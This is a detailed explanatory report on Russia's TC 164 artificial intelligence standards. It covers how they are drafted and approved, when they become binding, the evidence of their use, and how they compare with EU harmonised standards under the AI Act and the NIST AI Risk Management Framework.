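# Russia's TC 164 artificial intelligence standards: how they have been assessed and what they do for AI safety

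## What TC 164 is and what force its standards have

Technical Committee 164 "Artificial Intelligence" (TC 164) writes Russia's national AI standards. A standard sets common terms, test methods or requirements for a product or process, so that makers, buyers and regulators can work from the same document. Rosstandart, the federal agency for technical regulation and metrology, created the committee in July 2019, supervises it and approves its standards. By mid-2025 Russia had about 150 AI standards, and Rosstandart's head describes the country as a world leader in the field. The standards are voluntary by default, so their effect on AI safety depends largely on who chooses to use them and who can be required to.

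### The committee and its international counterpart

Rosstandart set up TC 164 by Order No. 1732 of 25 July 2019, and the committee first met on 6 August. The slides for that meeting, TC 164's *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), list Sergey Garbuk of the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, as chair and RVC, a state-owned venture capital company, as secretariat. According to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference* (2025), Garbuk was still chair in December 2025 and was also acting director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific and technical information. The Institute of the Information Society is well informed about the committee but not independent of it, because it is a member, it drafts standards, and its board chairman,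 Yuri Hohlov, heads the committee's subcommittee on data.

Only organisations can join a technical committee such as TC 164. Russia's standardisation law, Federal Law No. 162-FZ, *О стандартизации в Российской Федерации* (2015), defines a technical committee as a form of cooperation between legal entities registered in the country, state bodies, local authorities and state corporations. Applicants must explain why they want to take part. Rosstandart decides on the membership and appoints the chair. It may also dissolve a committee that goes a year without proposing a new or revised standard, which gives every committee some reason to keep proposing them.

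TC 164 had 63 member organisations at the end of 2022, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*, and 68 in June 2024, according to *AI regulation in Russia* (2024), an overview by the Moscow cybersecurity company Kaspersky. Members involved in drafting in 2022 included Moscow State University and several other universities, the technology company Yandex, the software association RUSSOFT, and a diagnostics centre of the Moscow health department. An organisation can also work in a single field. St Petersburg Polytechnic University helps to draft and review standards on the road transport subcommittee, which it announced it had joined in *Политех вошёл в состав ключевого подкомитета по стандартизации ИИ для транспорта*.

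TC 164 is also Russia's "mirror" of SC 42, the joint subcommittee through which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international AI standards. A mirror committee casts its country's vote in the international body, sends experts to work on drafts and introduces the finished standards in its country. The Institute of the Information Society reports that Russian experts worked on 23 SC 42 drafts in 2022.

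At first the committee also copied SC 42's internal structure. It had working groups on foundational standards, big data and applications, and its group on "quality of AI systems" corresponded to SC 42's group on "trustworthiness". A fifth Russian group, on education, had no counterpart. The data group became a subcommittee in August 2020. In March 2022 the committee decided to close the remaining working groups and adjusted its three subcommittees, on health care, data and transport, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov and Valentin Padzhev participated in the IV extraordinary meeting*. Two of the three cover sectors of the Russian economy, so TC 164 is now linked to SC 42 more through votes, experts and texts than through structure.

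### Three kinds of document

A GOST R is a full national standard, and its text may be Russian in origin or come from an ISO/IEC document. Many of the Russian-origin standards concern measurement. In 2019 the committee planned one for measuring how well software recognises forbidden items in airport X-ray images, to be drafted by an aviation research institute and St Petersburg Polytechnic. In the general approach outlined in the TC 164 slides, an evaluator tests an AI system and a qualified human operator on the same data, uses the operator's results to set the required level of quality, and certifies the system if it reaches that level.

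The mix of work in 2022 fits that plan. Of 46 federally funded drafts, 22 were standards for measuring quality, with test data sets, 17 were other original documents, and only seven were based on an international text.

Adopted standards go through a shorter process, since the main work is translation. For GOST R 72514-2026, on assessing the impact of an AI system on individuals and social groups, the Institute of the Information Society worked from its own Russian translation of ISO/IEC 42005:2025, according to its *National standard GOST R 72514-2026, prepared by IIS, has been published* (2026). It did the same with Volgograd State University for GOST R 72515-2026, a taxonomy of transparency based on ISO/IEC 12792:2025, according to its *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026). Both standards took effect on 1 May 2026. Adoption is the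 law's default. Under Article 15, drafters are to use international standards as their basis unless these do not suit Russian conditions, such as climate or technology, or Russia opposed the text when it came up for approval.

The third kind, the PNST, is a preliminary national standard. It is in force for at most three years, during which Rosstandart or the drafter is supposed to gather experience of its use. The label does not indicate where the text came from. PNST 836-2023, on functional safety and AI systems, is based on an ISO/IEC technical report.

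### From proposal to approval

Any interested party may propose a standard, including a manufacturer, a seller or a public authority. Rosstandart's head, Anton Shalaev, told the government newspaper Российская газета (*Глава Росстандарта Шалаев*, 2026) that it is a "myth" that the agency initiates new standards itself, and that the initiative often comes from producers. But whoever formally proposed them, the state paid for 46 of the 54 AI drafts of 2022, under a federal AI project and a multi-year programme of planned standards. Organisations funded the other eight themselves.

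After that the law lays down a fixed sequence, here in its wording of December 2020:

1. The drafter notifies the technical committee, which passes the notice to Rosstandart. The agency posts it online within seven days. The notice must identify any provisions that depart from the corresponding international standards.
2. Public discussion runs for at least 60 days. The drafter must list the comments, record what became of each and revise the text.
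3. The committee reviews the revised draft for up to 90 days. It checks terminology and completeness, and whether the drafter has dealt fully with the comments.
4. The committee sends Rosstandart a reasoned recommendation within seven days of finishing the review.
5. Rosstandart has 30 days to approve the draft as a GOST R, approve it as a PNST, or reject it.

These steps take a little over six months if discussion lasts the minimum period and everything else takes the maximum, not counting the drafter's revision time. *Стандарты для ИИ в финальной стадии*, an undated report by Шпунт, gives an example of the third step. TC 164 had published final versions of ten drafts, three on basic terms and seven on medical technology, and had sent two of the terminology drafts to its members for review by 11 May.

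A recommendation to approve a full GOST R requires consensus, and a member who doubts that the committee reached it can complain to Rosstandart within seven days. A preliminary standard (PNST) needs only a simple majority. If consensus fails, the committee can recommend rejection or send the draft forward as a PNST, so preliminary status may mean that a subject is new or that members disagreed. The published total does not separate the two cases. At the March 2022 meeting, a company representative proposed sending members the records of votes on draft standards, which suggests that members did not routinely receive them.

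A drafter can also aim for a PNST from the start. Rosstandart then posts the draft itself, public discussion again lasts at least 60 days, and the committee has up to 60 more days to review the draft. At least 90 days before the PNST expires, Rosstandart or the drafter must send the committee the results of monitoring its use. The committee then recommends cancelling the PNST unless it can agree on a full standard, in which case it recommends that.

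### How many standards there are

The published totals do not all count the same thing. Besides the figures from the Institute of the Information Society and Kaspersky, totals appear in seminar slides from Moscow State University, МГУ (2024), and in *Russia among world leaders in standardization of AI technologies*, which reports a figure Shalaev gave to the state news agency TASS.

| Date | Total | What the figure includes | Source |
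|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 68 | 40 documents approved through TC 164's work (26 GOST R and 14 PNST), plus earlier AI standards | Institute of the Information Society |
| March 2024 | 76 | 43 GOST R and 33 PNST, listed under TC 164's name | МГУ |
| June 2024 | More than 100 | AI standards in Russia, with no committee specified | Kaspersky |
| June 2025 | About 150 | AI standards in Russia, including medicine, transport and remote sensing, with no committee specified | TASS |

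The figures in the table cover different things, so they don't form one growth curve. The count rose from 76 in March to more than 100 in June, but the March figure is for TC 164 and the June one is for the whole country, so the wider definition probably accounts for at least part of the increase. The 150, often the first number outsiders see, also calls for caution because it is an official's round figure for a whole field, and other Russian committees deal with neighbouring subjects such as biometrics, information security and health informatics.

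Preliminary standards (PNST) made up 33 of the 76 documents in March 2024. They last at most three years, so most if not all of those in the 2022 total should by now have lapsed or become full standards. A tally that adds each new approval without removing expired documents would overstate how many are in force, and none of the four sources explains how it treats expired documents.

The June 2025 figure appears to be the latest public total. The catalogue has grown since then, and GOST R 72514 and 72515 are among the additions, but individual approvals are not enough to work out a total for 2026. For comparison, Российская газета reports that 41,500 GOST standards are in force across all subjects.

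### When a voluntary standard becomes binding

Article 4 of Law No. 162-FZ lists voluntary use as the first principle of Russian standardisation. Article 26 repeats the rule for both national and preliminary standards, unless Russian legislation provides otherwise. Rosstandart's approval therefore makes a TC 164 standard official without obliging anyone to follow it, though several things can make it binding.

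The clearest exception is in Article 26, which makes a national standard mandatory for a maker or service provider that publicly declares that a product complies with it. Citing the standard on a label or in a manual is enough. For example, if a company wrote in its user manual that its diagnostic software met a particular GOST R, it would have to meet that standard. The rule protects buyers against false claims, but a company can avoid the obligation by making no claim.

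A legal act can also bring a standard into play. Article 27 allows the government, ministries and certain state corporations to cite national standards in their regulations in order to secure technical and functional requirements. The citation has to identify the standard by name, number and dates. A health ministry order could, for example, require hospitals to use only image-analysis software tested by the method in a named GOST R, and a decree under the AI law of July 2026 could do something similar in another field. Article 27 itself only permits such references. The duty would come from the regulation, and its wording would decide whether the standard was compulsory or merely one accepted way to comply. Rosstandart must publish a list of the standards that regulations cite, which in principle makes this route the easiest to check from outside. (A separate law on technical regulation,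 No. 184-FZ, covers the use of standards to meet mandatory technical regulations, a function closer to that of the EU's harmonised standards.)

Summaries of the Russian system often say that contracts can also make a standard binding, though Articles 26 and 27 do not mention contracts. The closest provisions are Article 3, which lists the use of standards in supply and public procurement among the tasks of standardisation, and Article 21, which concerns manufacturers' own technical specifications. The binding force presumably comes from ordinary contract law. For example, a city buying a traffic-camera system can write a GOST R into the contract, and the supplier then owes compliance only to the city.

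Finally, Articles 4 and 6 of the law make standards mandatory, under procedures that the government sets, for defence products under state orders, for products that protect state secrets or other restricted information, and for nuclear safety. Documents on a government list concerning the safe organisation of road traffic are also mandatory. An AI component in a weapons system could fall under these rules even if the same component in a civilian product did not. The committee considered defence work from the beginning, since its 2019 slides list the state armaments programme among the programmes it meant to work with.

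Even when a standard is binding, companies have to do only what its text specifies. Under Article 4, standards should set requirements that can be checked, and a test method with a data set and a threshold fits this well. GOST R 72514 gives guidelines for organisations that carry out impact assessments. A regulator could order companies to follow it, but an inspector would find it harder to tell when a company had failed than with a test method.

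## The case for the standards and the case against them

Anton Shalaev, the head of Rosstandart, bases his claim of Russian leadership on test methods of this kind. He told TASS in June 2025 that other countries have standardised the AI technologies themselves, while Russia has concentrated on verifying, testing and evaluating a technology in a specific application. He repeated the point to Российская газета in August 2026. The committee's chair and several Russian legal scholars add that the standards build trust in AI and keep Russia close to international practice. Most of the critics are Russian engineers and security specialists. Few object to standardisation as such, but they complain that the standards lag behind the technology, or that they lack clear criteria and ways of checking compliance.

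### Testing AI by its use

Shalaev describes an approach that treats an AI system much like a measuring instrument. Someone who buys a thermometer wants to know how far off its readings may be within a certain range, but doesn't need to understand the physics. Similarly, an evaluator can measure how often a diagnostic program is right on a given kind of scan without examining the model inside it.

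A program that looks for cancer on scans can illustrate the steps of the general method in TC 164's 2019 slides. The example does not reproduce any particular GOST R standard.

1. The evaluator defines the use: the disease, the type of scanner, the patients and the decision that the program will support.
2. The evaluator collects scans that match this use and have a confirmed diagnosis, and keeps them from the developer.
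3. Qualified doctors read the scans, and their results set the level that the program must reach.
4. The program reads the same scans. The evaluator works out its share of correct answers and the margin of error.
5. If the program reaches the required level, the evaluator certifies it for that use. A hospital with different scanners or patients would need another test.

The third step is harder than it looks. In Шпунт's report on the draft medical standards, Vladimir Krylov, a scientific consultant at the software company Artezio, estimated that an average doctor diagnoses cancer correctly about 75% of the time and an elite clinic up to 97%. A hospital would have to decide how to judge a program that scores 85%, which is better than the average doctor but worse than the best clinics.

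Testing the program on more cases would not settle whether it passes. In his slides *О становлении отечественной системы сертификации технологий ИИ* (2026), Vladimir Los, a professor at the Russian State University for the Humanities, gives the usual formula for the margin of error. At 95% confidence, the true share of correct answers lies within p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the measured share and M is the number of cases. For 85 correct answers out of 100, the range is 78% to 92%, and for 850 out of 1,000 it is about 83% to 87%. Either way, the program beats Krylov's average doctor and falls short of his elite clinic, so whether it passes depends on which doctors the evaluator chose.

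Krylov complained that the medical drafts contained no method for comparing a program with a human. TC 164 could answer that its general approach is built on this comparison, but that helps a hospital only if the medical standards also include the comparison and a rule for choosing which doctors the program is compared with.

M. I. Zabezhailo raised a deeper doubt at TC 164's own extended meeting in December 2022. In his slides *О некоторых фундаментальных аспектах стандартизации в области ИИ* (2022), he wrote that topical questions still outnumbered acceptable answers. Engineers traditionally estimate a device's reliability from a representative sample of a stable population. Zabezhailo asked how to adapt this procedure when new and unforeseen data keep arriving, and how to mark the limits within which a trained system can be used correctly. He closed by asking how the current work on AI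 standards took these problems into account. The committee was open about such questions, and Garbuk himself spoke at the meeting about results and "problem issues", the state standardisation institute reported (Институт стандартизации, 2022). For the cancer program, this means that a certificate loses value as scanners and patients change, unless someone repeats the test.

Shalaev's contrast between Russia and other countries is also too simple. Nearly half of the federally funded drafts of 2022 were measurement standards, which supports him. But *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model* (Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko, 2025) singles out six AI standards that Rosstandart approved in October 2024, and judging by their titles, none is a test for one particular use. They include a reference architecture for big data, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a list of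 terms for road-building machinery. Work on tests for particular uses does continue. The news agency Прайм reported in *В России разработают стандарты для проверки работы электронных ассистентов* (2026) that Russia plans standards for testing drivers' aids such as lane keeping and automatic braking.

### Trust and international practice

Garbuk, TC 164's chair, links trust in a system to the decision whether to use it for its intended purpose under given conditions. In a talk covered by Институт стандартизации (2025), he argued that measuring a system's quality well lets people make that decision objectively and shows what would bring a weak system up to the required level. Members of the institute's scientific council expected his methods to make certification less laborious and its results more accurate. The institute helps carry out the standardisation programme, so this praise comes from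 a partner, and its account gives no figures for the labour saved.

Industry supporters in Шпунт's report made more practical arguments. Roman Titov of CrossTech Solutions Group said that teams of developers had lacked a common language. Sergey Ivanov of the IT group T1 said that a single format for requirements would make it easier to join separately built modules, the most expensive part of a project. The drafts were still under review, so both were describing expected benefits. Krylov expected that those who fund AI or decide to install it would make compliance a condition and that their trust would grow, but he doubted that a signed certificate would reassure doctors or patients.

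Buryaga and colleagues, of the Higher School of Economics (HSE), see standardisation as a way to strengthen security and confidence and to keep Russia in step with practice abroad. Their clearest example is GOST R ISO/IEC 24029-2-2024, a standard on the robustness of neural networks that is essentially an adapted translation of the ISO/IEC original. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?*, present technical standards as one part of a "hybrid" system, alongside legislation and ethics codes. All three work for Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat model and so has a stake in how Russia regulates AI.

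Shalaev praises Russia for taking a different path from other countries, while the scholars praise it for following them. Each description fits part of the catalogue, because Russian committees translate much of the material on management, data and transparency but write most of the tests for particular uses themselves.

The standards also have influence outside Russia. Buryaga and colleagues note that the Eurasian Economic Union and other groupings Russia belongs to often use Russian standards as a reference for their own. In October 2026 the Belarusian broadcaster ОНТ reported, in *Беларусь отмечает Всемирный день стандартизации*, that Belarus was introducing more than 20 AI standards developed jointly with Russian colleagues. Shalaev has also proposed an international standard for the use of AI in measurement. He told Российская газета in August 2026 that the BRICS countries were interested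 and that the outcome of the vote would be known by the end of the year. This is evidence that other standards bodies find the documents useful, but it doesn't show whether companies do.

### The number of standards

According to Neznamov and colleagues, the standardisation programme for 2021–2024 provided for 131 standards after the Ministry of Economic Development and Rosstandart amended it in December 2023. They list 14 areas, of which five are general: cross-sector standards, data, information infrastructure, quality and use cases. The other nine are road transport, water transport, education, health, industry, measuring instruments, construction, spatial data and remote sensing, and specialised equipment. A successor programme runs to 2030, and Институт стандартизации reports that its drafters used Garbuk's research.

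The obvious objection is that a large number of documents proves only that the committee is busy. The figure of 131 is also a planned total. Three months after the amendment, the catalogue listed 76 documents under TC 164's name.

Supporters can fairly reply that testing AI by use requires many documents, because a method for testing systems that read scans does not help with testing a lane-keeping system, and that 150 standards is well under 1% of the 41,500 GOST standards in force. The count is therefore little evidence of quality, good or bad, and weak support for a claim to world leadership.

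Upkeep is a more serious problem. Loran Akopyan, the head of the AI developer iPavlov, told Шпунт that AI standards would need revision at least every three to five years. For 150 documents, that means 30 to 50 revisions a year, compared with 54 documents in the whole 2022 drafting programme. Yulia Vdovina of the software company BSS wanted updates once or twice a year, which would mean 150 to 300 revisions. These figures are rough because other committees maintain some of the 150 documents, but as the catalogue grows, revisions alone could soon take up most of the available effort.

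Krylov thought that many of the medical drafts were out of date before approval. He said they assumed a model trained in isolation on labelled examples, which conflicted with the use of pre-trained models that developers adapt to a new task. He also said they left no room for systems that learn by reinforcement, or trial and reward. Titov replied that many new algorithms fit the existing standards and that only fundamentally new ones would require additions. A standard will age faster the more it describes how developers build and train a model, so the test-by-use approach has an advantage here. It examines only a program's answers and need not change when the training technique does.

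How much of the catalogue is translation? Neither group of scholars gives an overall share, and the partial figures differ widely:

| Group of documents | Total | With an ISO/IEC text as the basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded drafts, 2022 | 46 | 7 |
| Standards of October 2024 named by Buryaga and colleagues | 6 | 3 |

The second group is a handful that the scholars chose as noteworthy, so the table does not establish a trend. For the earlier years, even if TC 164 had adopted all 25 standards that SC 42 had published by March 2024, they would have made up about a third of its 76 documents. That is a rough ceiling, because translations of unfinished drafts or of texts from other international committees could raise the share. The charge that Russia has mostly relabelled foreign standards therefore looks wrong for the period up to 2024. The share may have grown since, because SC 42 keeps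 publishing and Russian law makes adoption the default.

### Evidence of use

Intellimetrics (Интеллометрика) should provide the best evidence. Neznamov and colleagues call it Russia's first cross-sector system of voluntary AI certification. It was added to the state register of voluntary schemes on 26 December 2023. Its rules (Интеллометрика, 2024) allow a company to apply to certify a product, service, process or management system. A certification body then checks it against national standards, the terms of a contract or the scheme's own documents, and a laboratory does the testing. Neznamov and colleagues expect the tests to follow TC 164's standards and to show that an algorithm performs as advertised in a specific environment.

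HSE created and runs the scheme. The university takes applications, signs contracts, admits certifiers and keeps the register of certificates. Its methodological centre also works with TC 164 to improve the standards that certifiers use, and Garbuk was at HSE when the committee first met. Because of these ties, problems found in testing can quickly reach the people who write the standards. But HSE also has an interest in the success of standards that its own scheme is supposed to show are useful. The separate certification bodies and an appeals commission with members from outside organisations offer some protection.

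Web searches have found neither a certificate issued under Intellimetrics nor a public register of certificates. This is only weak evidence that the scheme is little used, because a register may exist only on the scheme's own site. The scheme is also new, as HSE's procedure for admitting certifiers and laboratories, set out in a separate Интеллометрика document, dates from July 2024. But a certificate is most useful to a company when buyers can look it up, so there would be good reason to make a successful scheme's results easy to find.

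In one public example from June 2025, the Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) certified Yandex's management system for developing the YandexGPT model and offering it on Yandex's cloud platform. Yandex is a leading member of TC 164, but it was certified to the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001:2023, even though Rosstandart had approved a Russian adoption, GOST R ISO/IEC 42001-2024, eight months earlier. It chose a foreign certifier and the international label, perhaps because foreign customers recognise them. A supporter of the Russian standard could say that Yandex meets its substance in any case. One company does not represent the whole industry, and the example concerns management, where Russia adopted an international text, so it does not show whether there is demand for the tests Russia developed itself.

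The standards have the best chance of regular use in medicine. Software that counts as a medical product goes through state registration with the Federal Health Care Supervision Service, which has up to 50 working days to decide, not counting clinical testing. Rosstandart has approved 12 national standards for AI in clinical medicine. Neznamov and colleagues mention them alongside the registration rules but do not say that applicants must follow them. If the service's assessors accept a test under one of these standards as proof of quality, developers have a strong reason to use that standard, even though it is formally voluntary.

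Specialists who build or test AI were impatient in 2026. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026) wrote in *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* that people were already ignoring proposals for self-regulation and legislation that lacked clear criteria and tools for checking. All three work at the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, which is drafting a standard on secure AI development. Los thought existing work on AI quality was mostly declarative and too concerned with how systems are built. He wanted procedures for measuring what a model produces and for determining how long the measurements remain valid.

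Neither criticism mentions TC 164, and both in effect call for the kind of testing that Shalaev says Russia already standardises. They support his principle but raise doubts about how far the committee has put it into practice. Los also shows that language models are hard to test, because someone has to keep the reference questions and answers up to date and software has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

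### Who can require compliance

Supporters see it as an advantage that the standards are voluntary. Buryaga and colleagues argue for introducing regulation step by step, because rigid rules written too early could block a technology that lawmakers do not yet fully understand. The voluntary testing scheme Intellimetrics fits this approach, since one of its stated aims is to gather evidence for future technical regulations, which would be binding. The plan depends on enough companies volunteering to produce that evidence.

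Parliament has so far left the gap open. Buryaga and colleagues describe a draft law, under discussion in 2025, that would have sorted AI systems by risk, banned those with unacceptable risk, and required operators of high-risk systems to insure their liability. These risk classes could have given the standards a role in showing that a high-risk system was safe enough.

The AI law signed in July 2026 took another direction. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), it deals with "large fundamental models" of at least one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and mainly with two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. Both categories are for models from Russian companies that keep their data in Russia, but a national model may also contain foreign open-licence components. According to the law firm Firm.One's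 *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), developers of sovereign and national models must take organisational and technical safety measures, set rules of operation, and keep enough documentation for others to assess the model's safety. The firm lists insurance as optional for these developers and labelling of AI-generated material as optional for users.

Neither account mentions TC 164 or its standards. The duties are so general that a by-law could easily specify them by citing a GOST R standard, and ministries were still drafting the by-laws in July. But the law's safety duties fall on developers of large general-purpose models, whereas the committee's most distinctive work concerns narrower tools in medicine, transport and industry. A separate bill of March 2026, on the areas in which AI may be used, might suit those tools better. Firm.One listed it in July as still in progress.

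The only conformity check that the law clearly requires is an assessment of whether a model agrees with traditional Russian spiritual and moral values, which the model must pass to gain sovereign or national status. In August 2026 Yandex presented the government with a concept for the test data, as CNews reported in *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям*.

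Meanwhile, the information security regulator, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), is introducing binding technical requirements. Its Order No. 117, in force since March 2026, requires information to be protected when state systems use AI. According to Anton Basharin of Swordfish Security in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* (2026), the AI provisions require operators to protect data and models, set statistical criteria for unreliable answers, and respond when such answers occur. In April FSTEC approved a testing method with 117 requirements across nine stages of a system's life.

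A working group led by Pyotr Ganelin of the technology centre НТЦ ЦК plans to test AI products for entry in a register of trusted solutions. Los pointed out in May that no such register existed, although the order already allows "trusted" AI in security monitoring. Ganelin's slides, *Тестирование технологий искусственного интеллекта*, list the Academy of Cryptography and the Institute for System Programming among the active participants, but not TC 164. If the register becomes a condition for selling to the state, these groups may have more influence than TC 164 over how developers test AI in practice, unless they adopt its methods.

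Businesses have proposed independent testing grounds where developers could have the trustworthiness of their models checked. Ведомости reports in *Бизнес предложил тестировать доверие к нейросетям на независимых ИИ-полигонах* (2026) that the owner of an information system would remain liable for an AI model's failures even after a test had confirmed its safety. That rule would keep owners careful, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for a company to pay for a voluntary certificate.

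## Comparison with EU harmonised standards and the NIST framework

The limited reach of TC 164's standards can't be explained by their being voluntary, because the European Union's AI standards and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are voluntary too. Law and practice give companies more reason to follow the EU and US documents. Following an EU standard is the easiest way for a company to meet duties it already has, and some US states have written the NIST framework into their AI laws. Russia has so far attached few such consequences to its AI standards.

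### How an EU harmonised standard works

The EU's AI Act sets duties for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Many of the duties are broad. A system must, for instance, reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, fill in the technical detail. Article 40 of the Act and the EU's general regulation on standardisation give them legal effect in four steps:

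1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements to cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, draft the texts through their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21. Experts join through their national standards bodies. An annex maps each clause to the part of the Act that it supports.
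3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
4. The citation creates a presumption of conformity: the law assumes that whoever follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A maker of software that ranks job applicants could rely on a cited data-quality standard for the Act's rules on data, but would still have to show separately that people can oversee the system. The maker may also comply with the Act without using the standard, but then it has to make the whole case for compliance itself. Article 43, as enacted, adds an incentive for providers of biometric systems, who may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards and must otherwise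 bring in an outside assessor.

European Commission officials watch the drafting closely but do not write the standards or vote on them. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and about a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. Rosstandart likewise approves TC 164's standards, but it has no general AI statute to check them against.

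### One standard cited, the rest late

By October 2026 this process had produced one AI standard with legal effect, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

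The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. European Parliament Research gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides published by the Council of the EU give August 2026, which is more plausible because August 2025 was only two months after the request. EN 18286, adopted in July 2026, met only the later date, and the other standards missed both.

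*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to speed up the work, which lets a draft skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation then go into the next version, so companies may receive a first edition with known faults.

Lawmakers postponed the duties, citing the missing standards as one reason. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, passed in June 2026, with Parliament's position dated 16 June and the Council's decision 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The European Trade Union Confederation expected the package to have little effect on JTC 21's work (ETUC, *AI standardisation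 Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because they considered it impractical to hold companies to them before the standards were ready, which is good evidence of how much a voluntary standard can matter. Russia has not had to delay any comparable duty because a GOST R standard was unfinished.

It is unclear, however, whether the citation of EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. In its original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, Article 40 grants high-risk systems a presumption only for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter (Articles 8 to 15), and Article 17 is in the next section. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promises companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity" with Article 17,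 which is less than a presumption. On a literal reading of the original text, following EN 18286 would be strong evidence of compliance but would not create a formal presumption, unless the 2026 amendments or the citing decision extended the presumption to Article 17.

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

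### The NIST framework

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023. Congress had told it to write one in 2020 but did not oblige companies to use it. The framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. For a hospital that wants to install the cancer-detection program from the earlier example, they would look roughly like this:

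- **Govern:** the hospital decides who answers for the program, who may switch it off and how staff report problems. This function runs through the other three.
- **Map:** it writes down what the program is for, which patients it affects and where it might fail, for instance on scans from an unfamiliar machine.
- **Measure:** it tests the program for accuracy, bias and security, and keeps testing after installation.
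- **Manage:** it uses the results to decide whether to go ahead, what to fix first and when to withdraw the program.

Under these functions NIST lists 72 more specific outcomes. One is that an organisation measures performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, which is close to the principle that Shalaev presents as Russia's speciality. But NIST supplies no test data or pass mark and does not certify compliance. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so two hospitals could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about a program that is right 85% of the time.

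In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers models that produce text, images and other content. The profile describes 12 risks, including confident false answers, leaks of personal data and help with making chemical or biological weapons. It suggests just over 200 actions and links them to the outcomes in the main framework. NIST could therefore respond to a new technology without rewriting its core document, whereas TC 164's testing approach needs a new method for almost every new use.

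The framework is also subject to political pressure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it, but version 1.0 was still current at the end of 2025.

The NIST framework is influential partly because it is free, applies to any sector and gives buyers a ready set of questions for suppliers. US state legislators have also added legal incentives to use it. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers a violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, as benchmarks for companies' risk programmes, but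 legislators postponed the law in 2025.

### The three systems side by side

Published comparisons that include Russia are mostly legal surveys. Buryaga and colleagues group Russia with the majority of countries, which rely on codes, declarations and standards. They treat the EU's dedicated AI law as the exception. Kaspersky contrasts the EU's fixed risk groups with a Russian approach that regulates strictly only where the state sees a critical need. On both accounts, the weak legal backing for TC 164's standards reflects deliberate policy rather than an oversight by the committee.

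Neither source compares the documents feature by feature. The table is therefore an inference from the laws and texts themselves.

| | TC 164 standards | EU harmonised standards | NIST AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | None by default; a regulation, a contract or a company's own public claim can make them binding | Presumption of conformity after citation | None in federal law; some state laws refer to it |
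| Who writes them | Member organisations; Rosstandart approves | Experts in JTC 21; the Commission checks and cites | NIST, after public consultation |
| Breadth | About 150 Russian AI standards, many for a single use | Ten areas requested; one standard cited | One general framework with added profiles |
| Testability | High for test methods, lower for guidelines | EN 18286 covers processes; accuracy and robustness standards still to come | Low, because there are no thresholds |
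| Access to the text | Many texts free to read online | On sale | Free |
| Evidence of use | Little in public | Too early, since high-risk duties start in December 2027 | References in laws and company policies, but no register of users |

Russia's test methods compare well with EN 18286 on testability, because an auditor using the European standard mainly examines how a company organises its work. The EU wrote its law first and is still waiting for most of the standards, while Russia began with standards and has few general legal duties for them to support.

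EU standards are voluntary largely in name, because a company that fails to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties will face fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. That pressure comes from the Act rather than the standards. Russia could create similar pressure by citing GOST R standards in binding regulations, and the standards themselves would stay voluntary. Ministries and parliament are therefore mainly responsible for the gap, though TC 164 is responsible for whether its texts are clear enough to cite.

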